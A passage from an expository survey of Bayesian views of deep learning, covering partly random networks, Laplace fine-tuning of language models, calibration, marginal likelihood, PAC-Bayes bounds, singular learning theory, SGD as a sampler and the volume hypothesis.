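Much of the difficulty comes from treating millions of weights as random. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and co-authors argued that this is unnecessary. They proved that a network can represent essentially any distribution over n outputs if n of its biases are random and the rest of its parameters are fixed.

A network with one output can use a single standard normal number z to produce a 1 with probability 0.7 and a 0 otherwise, by outputting 1 whenever z is below 0.52. The layers after z can learn this rule, with a different cut-off for each input x. Later layers can therefore turn a random bias early in the network into whatever distribution is required. In experiments with four kinds of inference and eight datasets, Sharma and co-authors found no systematic benefit from making all the weights random.

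The theorem proves that such a network exists, but not that training will find it or that the resulting spread will be wide for unfamiliar inputs, which is the main thing people want from epistemic uncertainty.

A common compromise is to treat only the last layer's weights as random. The earlier layers turn an input into a list of features, and the last layer is an ordinary Bayesian regression on them. A last layer that maps 512 features to 10 classes has only 5,120 weights, few enough to store the covariance of every pair.

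The fixed layers then determine which inputs count as unfamiliar. Suppose the only training input has features (1, 0), the prior is standard normal and the noise variance is 0.1. A new input with features (0, 1) gets a variance of 1, the same as under the prior. A new input with features (1, 0) gets a variance of 0.09, however different the original image looked. If the early layers map a strange photograph to the features of a car, its variance will be as low as the car's.

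### Large language models

In a large language model, the numbers learned during low-rank fine-tuning are a natural choice of parameters for a posterior. This method keeps the original weights fixed and adds to each chosen weight matrix the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and an inner dimension of 8, this means learning 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. In 2023, Adam Yang and co-authors used a Laplace approximation to the posterior over these numbers and reported considerably better calibration than ordinary fine-tuning, which tends to make models overconfident when the dataset is small.

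The resulting model is a partly random network. Its posterior describes what the fine-tuning examples leave uncertain. It doesn't capture uncertainty about whether the original model learned something false from its training text, because the original weights still have single values.

Any such method has to beat temperature scaling, which takes almost no extra computation. Temperature scaling divides the network's final scores by one number, chosen on held-out data, before turning them into probabilities. This temperature acts on the outputs of one network, unlike the temperature of a posterior. If the scores for two possible answers are 4 and 0, the network gives the first a probability of 98%. Dividing the scores by 2 lowers that to 88%.

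This correction is often enough to fix a consistently overconfident model, so better calibration on familiar questions is weak evidence for a posterior. Calibration alone is also easy to achieve. A model that answers 70% of questions correctly and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check.

Temperature scaling cannot change how two-answer questions rank by confidence, because it applies the same temperature to all of them. It also can't distinguish a question on which several plausible fine-tuned models disagree from one on which they all assign 50% to each answer. In principle, a posterior over the low-rank weights can distinguish these cases. A fair test would check whether disagreement among models sampled from the posterior identifies wrong answers better than the plain model's confidence does, on questions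 unlike the fine-tuning data and after tuning both methods' temperatures.

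## What the Bayesian view explains about generalisation

The question of how confident a network should be matters only if the network usually gets new examples right, and it isn't obvious why it does. In 2016, Chiyuan Zhang and co-authors gave the CIFAR-10 photographs random labels and trained standard networks on them. The networks learned every random label, with only moderately more computation than the correct labels required. Memorising random labels doesn't help a network classify new photographs, yet networks of the same design classify them well when trained on the correct labels.

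Classical learning theory bounds the gap between training and test error using a model's capacity, roughly the range of labellings it can fit. This bound is uninformative for a model that can fit any labelling. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) ask why training on correct labels selects a function that generalises, when so many other functions fit the training set equally well. In Bayesian terms, these functions have the same likelihood, so only the prior can make one more probable than another.

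### The Occam effect in ten coin tosses

One model of a coin fixes the chance of heads at 50%, while a flexible model treats it as unknown and equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. The flexible model can always fit the data at least as well, because it includes the fair coin as a special case. If ten tosses give six heads, a 60% chance of heads gives the observed sequence a probability of 0.00119, against 0.00098 for a fair coin.

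The marginal likelihood averages over all the biases instead of picking the best one, so under the flexible model each number of heads from 0 to 10 has probability 1/11.

| Heads in ten tosses | Probability, fair coin | Probability, unknown bias | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20.5% | 9.1% | 2.3 to 1 for the fair coin |
| 9 | 0.98% | 9.1% | 9.3 to 1 for the unknown bias |

The flexible model assigns probability to lopsided results, so it has less left for balanced ones. Six heads therefore favour the simpler model, although we built no preference for simplicity into the calculation. MacKay and others call this an automatic Occam's razor.

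The marginal likelihood equals the probability of the data under the best-fitting bias, multiplied by a penalty called the Occam factor. This factor is roughly the width of the posterior divided by the width of the prior. It falls from 0.36 for six heads in ten tosses to 0.12 for 60 heads in 100, because the additional tosses rule out more of the biases that the prior allowed.

### Wide support and well-placed probability

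People get good results with enormous networks, even though the coin example seems to favour small models. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (Wilson and Izmailov, 2020) explains this by distinguishing a model's support from its inductive biases. The support is the set of datasets to which the model gives nonzero probability, and the inductive biases are how it divides probability among them. Wilson and Izmailov argue that a good model has wide support and puts most of its probability on the kinds of data that occur.

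A third coin model has both properties. It gives the fair coin a prior probability of 99% and an unknown bias the remaining 1%. After six heads in ten tosses, it still predicts heads with a probability of 50%. After nine heads in ten, the probability of a biased coin has risen only to 8.6%. After 90 heads in 100 tosses, that probability is almost 100%, and the model predicts heads with a probability of 89%. The model can represent every bias the flexible model can, but it behaves like the simple model until the data strongly favour a biased coin.

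For images, Wilson and Izmailov contrast a linear model, whose support is too narrow, with a very large fully connected network, which spreads its probability too evenly. A convolutional network can also represent almost anything, but its architecture favours functions that suit images. On this view, a model's number of parameters is a poor guide to how well it generalises.

Neural networks can fit images with random labels perfectly, yet they generalise when trained on correct labels. Experiments testing the Bayesian account of this puzzle found that Gaussian processes do the same, so the behaviour isn't peculiar to neural networks. Bayesian neural networks could also fit noisy labels, but their marginal likelihood was much higher for the correct ones.

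This account describes what a good prior would have to look like, but it doesn't by itself show that standard networks have one. Gelada and Buckman raised this objection to vague priors on weights.

### When the marginal likelihood picks the wrong model

MacKay proposed in 1992 using the marginal likelihood to choose between networks without a test set, since it should penalise needless flexibility. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) shows that this can go badly wrong, because the marginal likelihood measures how probable the data were under the model before any learning, whereas we care about predictions after learning.

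The chain rule of probability makes the difference clear:

log p(D) = log p(D1) + log p(D2|D1) + … + log p(Dn|D1,…,Dn−1)

Each term measures how well the model predicts one data point from those before it. The last terms resemble a test on new data, but the first terms, which depend almost entirely on the prior, count just as much.

Suppose 100 measurements with noise variance 1 have an average of 1. A prior with mean zero and variance 1 gives a posterior mean of 0.990, and one with variance 10,000 gives 1.000. The two models make practically the same predictions for new measurements, but the marginal likelihood is 61 times higher for the model with prior variance 1.

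Lotfi and colleagues give an example in which the worse model has the higher marginal likelihood. They generated 100 points from a sum of sines and cosines with nine frequencies, then compared a model with nine frequencies to one with only three. The larger model fitted the true curve much better. Its log marginal likelihood was 28.9, against 53.8 for the smaller model, so the data were about 65 billion times more probable under the smaller model. Once there were more than 50 points, the larger model predicted the next point better, but the smaller model had the higher marginal likelihood until there were 297.

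The prior was part of the problem because it gave every coefficient the same variance, while the true coefficients shrank as the frequency rose. A nine-frequency model whose prior variances shrank in the same way did well both early and late.

Estimates of the marginal likelihood from the Laplace approximation failed in a similar way for 25 convolutional and residual networks trained on small photographs. With a narrow prior on the weights, the estimate was positively correlated with test accuracy. Widening the prior made the correlation negative, although it had little effect on the accuracy itself. Choosing the best width for each layer separately made the correlation positive again.

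Some of this comes from the Laplace approximation, which measures only one peak of the posterior. Suppose x is sin(w) plus noise, and w is equally likely to be anywhere between −α and α. Making α ten times larger gives about ten times as many equally good peaks, so the true marginal likelihood stays about the same. The Laplace estimate falls to a tenth of its value because it counts only one of them.

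The conditional marginal likelihood fixes this by dropping the early terms and keeping only the predictions made after the model has seen most of the data. In the frequency example, after conditioning on 85 points, it was higher for the nine-frequency model, at 28.9 against 11.45. The 28.9 must be an error, since the noise limits the expected score on the remaining points to about 14, but the ordering matches how well the two models predicted at that stage. Across the 25 networks, the conditional version was positively correlated with accuracy whatever the width of the prior. The largest convolutional networks were outliers because they were overconfident, and correcting their confidence improved the match.

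The more data we condition the marginal likelihood on, the closer it comes to an ordinary score on held-out data. This repair works by removing most of the difference between the marginal likelihood and validation.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

A second line of work uses priors to guarantee a maximum test error. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Let P be a distribution over networks that we choose before seeing the data, and let Q be any distribution that we choose afterwards. With probability at least 1−δ over the draw of n training examples,

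average test error under Q ≤ average training error under Q + √[(KL(Q‖P) + log(n/δ) + 2)/(2n−1)]

With 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a KL divergence of 1,000 nats adds 9 percentage points to the training error, and 10,000 nats adds 29.

The bound resembles Bayesian inference because it gets looser as Q moves away from P. But it holds even if P isn't anyone's belief and Q isn't the posterior. A badly chosen P makes the bound loose but still true, whereas a badly chosen prior can make a Bayesian's conclusions wrong.

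If Q is a single network, its KL divergence from P is the number of nats needed to describe that network in a code based on P. In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022), Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues therefore looked for networks with short descriptions. They trained only a small number of random combinations of the weights and rounded the trained values to a few levels. Their best network for MNIST digits took up 0.38 kilobytes, or about 2,100 nats. The formula above would add 13 percentage points to its training error. With a tighter version, they proved a test error of at most 11.6%.

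This approach directly answers the random-label puzzle. Any network that reproduces 50,000 random labels from ten classes must contain about 115,000 nats of information. The formula then adds 107 percentage points to the training error, so it guarantees nothing. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the labels of CIFAR-10, their bound was 100% at every level of compression. Shuffling the pixels instead made convolutional networks much harder to compress and removed their advantage over fully connected ones.

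The guarantees are still loose on harder data. Some researchers get much tighter bounds by training P on part of the data and measuring the KL divergence on the rest. In *Escaping Parameter Space*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) get tight bounds without P or Q. The table gives the best upper limits on test error from these three approaches.

| Dataset | PAC-Bayes, P chosen before the data | PAC-Bayes, P trained on part of the data | Göring and colleagues | Actual error of their network |
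|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11.6% | 1.4% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 58.2% | 16.6% | 12.4% | 4.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.6% | 44.4% | 44.6% | 19.4% |

The middle column is less informative than it looks. If we train a network on half the data and centre P on it, Q can stay close to P, so the KL divergence is almost zero. The bound is then roughly the network's error on the other half plus a margin. Lotfi and colleagues found that this plain held-out estimate was at least as good as earlier bounds of this kind. They conclude that only a P chosen before seeing the data can help to explain why learning worked.

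Göring and colleagues train five networks, each on four fifths of the data. For each network, a nearest-neighbour classifier labels held-out images using the labels of the training images closest to them in the last hidden layer. Their bound on the error of a network trained on all the data adds three rates: how often the nearest-neighbour classifier is wrong, how often it disagrees with the network whose hidden layer it uses, and how often that network disagrees with the one trained on all the data. For their best CIFAR-10 network, these rates were 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2%, before the statistical margins. They suggest that bounds based on weights are loose because the final layer is fragile. When they added noise to the weights of one network, its accuracy fell to 67%, while the nearest-neighbour classifier using its hidden layer kept 84%.

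*Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) notes that, if the only goal is to know the test error, the best bounds are still much weaker than an estimate from held-out data. Holding out 10,000 images gives a margin of error of about 1.2 points.

The first informative bounds for language models applied only to heavily compressed versions of GPT-2 that wrote ungrammatical text. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) counts each token, rather than each document, as an example. This makes n far larger, and the paper obtains informative bounds for models with up to 70 billion parameters. As with the image networks, the bounds apply to compressed models. Lotfi and colleagues also note that their bounds favour smaller networks, although larger ones tend to generalise better in practice.

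### An effective number of parameters

A standard approximation to the log marginal likelihood charges a model for each of its d parameters:

log p(D) ≈ log p(D|best weights) − (d/2) log n

A ResNet-18 image classifier has 11.7 million weights. With 50,000 training examples, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) penalises it by about 63 million nats. Guessing uniformly among ten classes gives a total log loss of only 115,000 nats, so BIC would rank random guessing above the ResNet-18 even if the network fit every label perfectly.

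The rule assumes that every parameter matters separately. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory replaces d/2 with a number λ, the learning coefficient, so that 2λ acts as an effective number of parameters. (Toure and Stephens use "singular" in a different sense.) The coefficient measures how fast the volume of good weights shrinks as we demand a better fit.

Suppose two models each have two weights drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1, and the true output is always zero. The first model computes a·x1 + b·x2, so it fits the data only if both weights are close to zero. The second is a chain of two linear layers that computes a·b·x, so only the product has to be close to zero. With 10,000 examples, we can detect a slope of roughly 0.01.

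| Model | Share of weights with slopes below 0.01 | Share below 0.005 | Falls by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weight | 1% | 0.5% | 2 |
| Two separate weights | 0.0079% | 0.0020% | 4 |
| Chain of two weights | 5.6% | 3.1% | 1.8 |

Halving the tolerance halves the share for one weight and quarters it for two separate weights. For the chain, halving the tolerance divides the share by a factor that approaches 2 as the tolerance shrinks, so the chain behaves like a model with one weight. Its λ is ½, so its effective number of parameters is 1.

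The number of effective parameters can also depend on the process that generated the data. A unit that computes a·tanh(wx) has two effective parameters if the data come from such a unit with nonzero weights, because its height and steepness both matter. If the data contain no signal, the number drops to one, because setting either weight to zero makes the output zero. A large network can therefore have a small complexity penalty when the pattern in the data is simple.

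The Laplace approximation fails in such cases because it infers the width of the posterior from the curvature of the loss. In the chain, that curvature is zero at the point where both weights are zero. *From Global to Local* (2025) tests sampling methods for estimating the coefficient on deep linear networks, where an exact formula is known. For most other networks, sampling is the only option. The theory describes the posterior, so we still need to know whether ordinary training ends up where the posterior puts its probability.

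### Is gradient descent a sampler?

Stochastic gradient descent estimates each step from a few examples, so its path is noisy. With a constant learning rate, it keeps bouncing around the optimum. Stephan Mandt and co-authors, in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017), treat the points it visits as samples from a distribution and choose the settings that bring that distribution closest to the posterior.

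Suppose we estimate a mean from 100 observations with variance 1. With a flat prior, the posterior variance is 0.01. Each training step picks one observation at random and moves the estimate towards it by a fraction η of the distance, where η is the learning rate. The estimate ends up varying around the optimum with variance η/(2−η). A learning rate of 0.02 gives a variance of 0.0101, almost the same as the posterior's. A learning rate of 0.2 gives 0.111, as if the posterior had a temperature of 11. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives a more general result, in which the temperature for a given dataset is proportional to the learning rate divided by the number of examples per step. This result assumes small steps, few examples per step, and noise that changes slowly as the weights move.

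A single learning rate usually can't match the posterior variance in every direction. Suppose a regression has two unrelated inputs, and the values of the second are ten times smaller. With 100 examples and noise variance 1, the posterior variances of the weights are 0.01 and 1. Because the gradient noise is also smaller for the second weight, a learning rate that matches the first variance gives both weights a variance of 0.01 in equilibrium. That is 100 times too small for the second weight, which the data determine poorly.

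Gradient descent with small steps would sample from a posterior, at some temperature, if its noise were equally strong in every direction and at every point in weight space. Langevin dynamics meets this condition by adding independent Gaussian noise to every weight. *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (2026) treats ordinary gradient descent as identical to Langevin dynamics except that its noise has more structure.

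Most training also lowers the learning rate over time, so the weights stop moving. The result is not necessarily the limit of a posterior as its temperature falls to zero. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) points out that it matters whether time goes to infinity before or after the noise goes to zero. With a little noise and unlimited time, the weights visit every valley of the loss in proportion to its posterior probability, whereas with no noise they stay in the valley where they started. If two valleys are equally deep and one is ten times wider, the noisy weights spend 91% of their time in the wide valley, while the noiseless weights end there only as often as their random starting values lead to it.

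### Comparing trained networks with the posterior

Two procedures can have different distributions over weights but similar distributions over functions, and functions are what matter for generalisation. Mingard and colleagues compared them directly, using classification tasks with two classes. They defined a function by the labels it gives to the images in a test set. They then compared two probabilities:

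- **P_SGD(f|S)** is the probability that training from random starting weights, stopped as soon as the network fits the training set S perfectly, ends at function f.
- **P_B(f|S)** is the probability of f if we draw random weights and keep only the networks that fit S perfectly.

The second is an exact Bayesian posterior, with a likelihood of 1 for functions that fit and 0 for all others.

"Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost" trained between 10,000 and a million networks per experiment and counted how often each function appeared. It compared these frequencies with P_B, the probability of getting each function by drawing random weights until the network fits the training set. Drawing weights this way would take far too long, so the paper estimated P_B with a Gaussian process, which very wide networks approach. The two probabilities were strongly correlated across several architectures,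 optimisers and datasets. P_B varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude between functions that fitted the training set equally well, and the functions with high P_B were simple and had low test error.

These experiments supply the evidence that the argument about priors lacked. Gelada and Buckman doubted that a vague prior on weights would favour networks that work on new images, but here it did, by a very large margin.

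Mingard and colleagues conclude that networks generalise mainly because of their architecture, through its prior over functions, and that the optimiser has a smaller effect. For example, changing the batch size measurably altered the probabilities, but adjusting the learning rate could compensate.

These results call for caution because the tasks had only two classes and the posterior came from an infinite-width approximation. With the usual classification loss, P_B was calculated only for functions that training had found. A strong correlation over hundreds of orders of magnitude can also leave large differences between individual probabilities. If training finds one function 30% of the time and the posterior gives it 3%, the two values are close on that scale, but the average test error could differ noticeably. The Monte Carlo benchmark in the previous section found a clear difference in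 accuracy between the posterior average and a single trained network.

Baglioni and colleagues use the low-temperature posterior as a stand-in for trained networks, on the grounds that the two typically generalise about equally well. A theory of architectures then does not need to model the optimiser. The posterior can predict test error well even if training does not sample from it.

### Guessing weights at random

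Another way to remove the optimiser is to draw random weights until a network fits the training set. Ping-yeh Chiang and co-authors did this and called the procedure Guess and Check. In 2022 they proposed the volume hypothesis, which holds that networks that generalise well take up much more of the space of good fits than networks that don't. Gradient descent would then find them mainly because they take up so much of that space. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) notes that this hypothesis makes similar predictions to Mingard and colleagues' hypothesis, since networks usually start from random weights.

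A standard argument bounds a function's test error using its volume, the probability that random weights produce it. Suppose this probability is 10^−20 and the function fits 600 training examples perfectly. With 95% confidence, its test error is then at most (ln 10^20 + ln 20)/600, or 8.2%. For a function with probability 10^−200, the limit would be 77%. The bound depends on this prior probability rather than on the number of parameters, and it requires no averaging over networks.

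Direct tests of the hypothesis have given conflicting results. Peleg and Hein, in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024), ran Guess and Check with up to 32 examples and two classes, and the networks it found generalised worse than those trained by gradient descent. A function chosen uniformly at random fits 32 such labels about once in 4.3 billion attempts, so the method can't handle much larger training sets. A 2026 study by Yang and co-authors (unrelated to the transformer theorem discussed earlier) used much larger training sets and a method from molecular simulation. In many of their models, the most common networks with low training loss generalised as well as carefully trained ones, or better.

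Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the size of the training set explained the conflict. They studied networks with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each equal to 1 or −1, on two datasets of small images. To estimate how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy, they used a random walk that flips the signs of a few weights at a time. The walk becomes less likely to return to a combination the more often it has visited it. The corrections needed to make it visit all combinations equally often give an estimate of how common each one is.

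They then took the most common test accuracy among networks with perfect training accuracy and compared it with the accuracy from gradient descent. The advantage of gradient descent generally shrank as the training set grew from 30 to 300 to 600 images. This fits both earlier results, since the optimiser's bias matters a great deal with very few examples, while the architecture's prior accounts for most of the generalisation with more. It isn't yet known whether the trend holds for ordinary weights and training sets a hundred times larger.

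Lotfi and colleagues' compression bounds support the same conclusion. Their best error bounds were 11.6% for MNIST and 74.7% for CIFAR-10 with noisy gradients, and 11.2% and 75.3% with exact gradients. The noise in gradient descent therefore isn't necessary for these guarantees, though a bound of 75% is too loose to detect moderate differences in the actual error.

Generalisation depends on a network's depth and width as well as on the data. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that approximate a matrix by a product of several others. It proves that generalisation under Guess and Check improves as the product gets deeper but gets worse as the factors get wider. The volume hypothesis can therefore hold for one architecture and fail for another, even in this simple setting.

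### What the layers explain

The Occam effect does not need layers, since it appears in the coin models, which have none. PAC-Bayes bounds hold for any set of functions, and Gaussian processes showed the same behaviour with random labels. In these arguments, depth matters only because it changes which functions are probable under the prior. To find out what a hierarchy contributes, we need to identify the problems that require one.

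Mossel (2016), in *Deep Learning and Hierarchal Generative Models*, studies data generated by a hierarchy. His simplest models resemble those biologists use for evolution, in which a value at the root of a tree passes down the branches and changes at random along the way. In other versions, features interact and representations change between levels. The learners see both labelled and unlabelled examples. He defines classes of algorithms that are not deep and proves that they can extract far less information from such data than the best deep algorithms, which classify correctly with high probability.

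Daniely (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models*, proves that gradient descent can learn all the labels in a hierarchy when it trains a residual network one layer at a time. In a residual network, each layer adds a correction to the output of the one before. Each example can have many labels, which form levels that the algorithm doesn't know about. Labels in the first level are simple functions of the input, and those in each later level are simple functions of labels below them. In a photograph, "curved line" might be in one level, "wheel" in a higher one and "car" above that. A function is simple here if its sign matches that of a low-degree polynomial whose coefficients aren't too large. The number of examples and the amount of computation needed grow only polynomially with the size of the problem.

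The intermediate labels help by replacing one large search with smaller ones. Suppose the final label indicates whether an odd number of 16 particular inputs, out of 100, are switched on. There are about 10^18 ways to choose the 16 inputs, and knowing the values of any 15 gives no information about the label. Now suppose each example also has labels of the same kind for eight pairs of these inputs, four groups of four and two groups of eight. Finding the two inputs that determine a pair's label means checking 4,950 possibilities. Each later label depends on just two labels already learned.

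The theorem relies on the strong assumption that every training example comes with all its correct labels. Daniely acknowledges that a picture of a dog usually has the label "dog" but not "animal", but argues that the internet still supplies a huge number of labels at every level of difficulty. Training one layer at a time also differs from standard practice, where all the layers change together.

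In both results, "hierarchical" describes the data or the labels. Mossel's data come from a hierarchical probability model, but the learner that benefits is an algorithm with many layers, which need not contain random variables. Daniely's labels are fixed functions of the input. His network has a single value for each weight, and its success doesn't depend on a posterior over the weights. The results support the idea that deep networks suit problems with hierarchical structure, but they don't imply that the networks are hierarchical Bayesian models.

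### Depth and averaging

The benefits of depth and of Bayesian averaging are easy to confuse because a Bayesian neural network can have both. We can separate them by changing either depth or averaging while holding the other fixed.

The ordinary network and the Monte Carlo reference in the previous section's benchmark both had 20 layers, so depth can't explain the reference's higher accuracy. As a network grows, its test error can fall, rise and then fall again, a pattern called double descent. Wilson and Izmailov found that averaging over several regions of good weights removed the rise, so larger networks were consistently better.

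Depth can help a single network without averaging, as in Daniely's theorem. Alexander and colleagues' proof concerns random networks drawn one at a time, so it needs neither averaging nor gradient descent. Very wide Bayesian networks average over all their weights at any depth, but their kernels are fixed and can't adapt to the labels.

Göring and colleagues' experiments suggest that much of the benefit of depth comes from the hidden representations. They trained six-layer networks on photographs of house numbers, adding a penalty that pushed apart the hidden representations of images from the same class. Accuracy on the training images stayed near 100%, while accuracy on new images fell towards the 10% expected from guessing. Two networks can therefore fit the training labels equally well but differ greatly in accuracy on new images because of how their hidden layers arrange the data.

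They also found that as networks got wider, a nearest-neighbour classifier based on the last hidden layer improved steadily, without the hump seen in double descent. The hump came from the final layer, which at intermediate widths made poor use of the representation beneath it. If that is right, averaging may remove the hump by compensating for an unreliable final layer, while the representation improves within each network separately.
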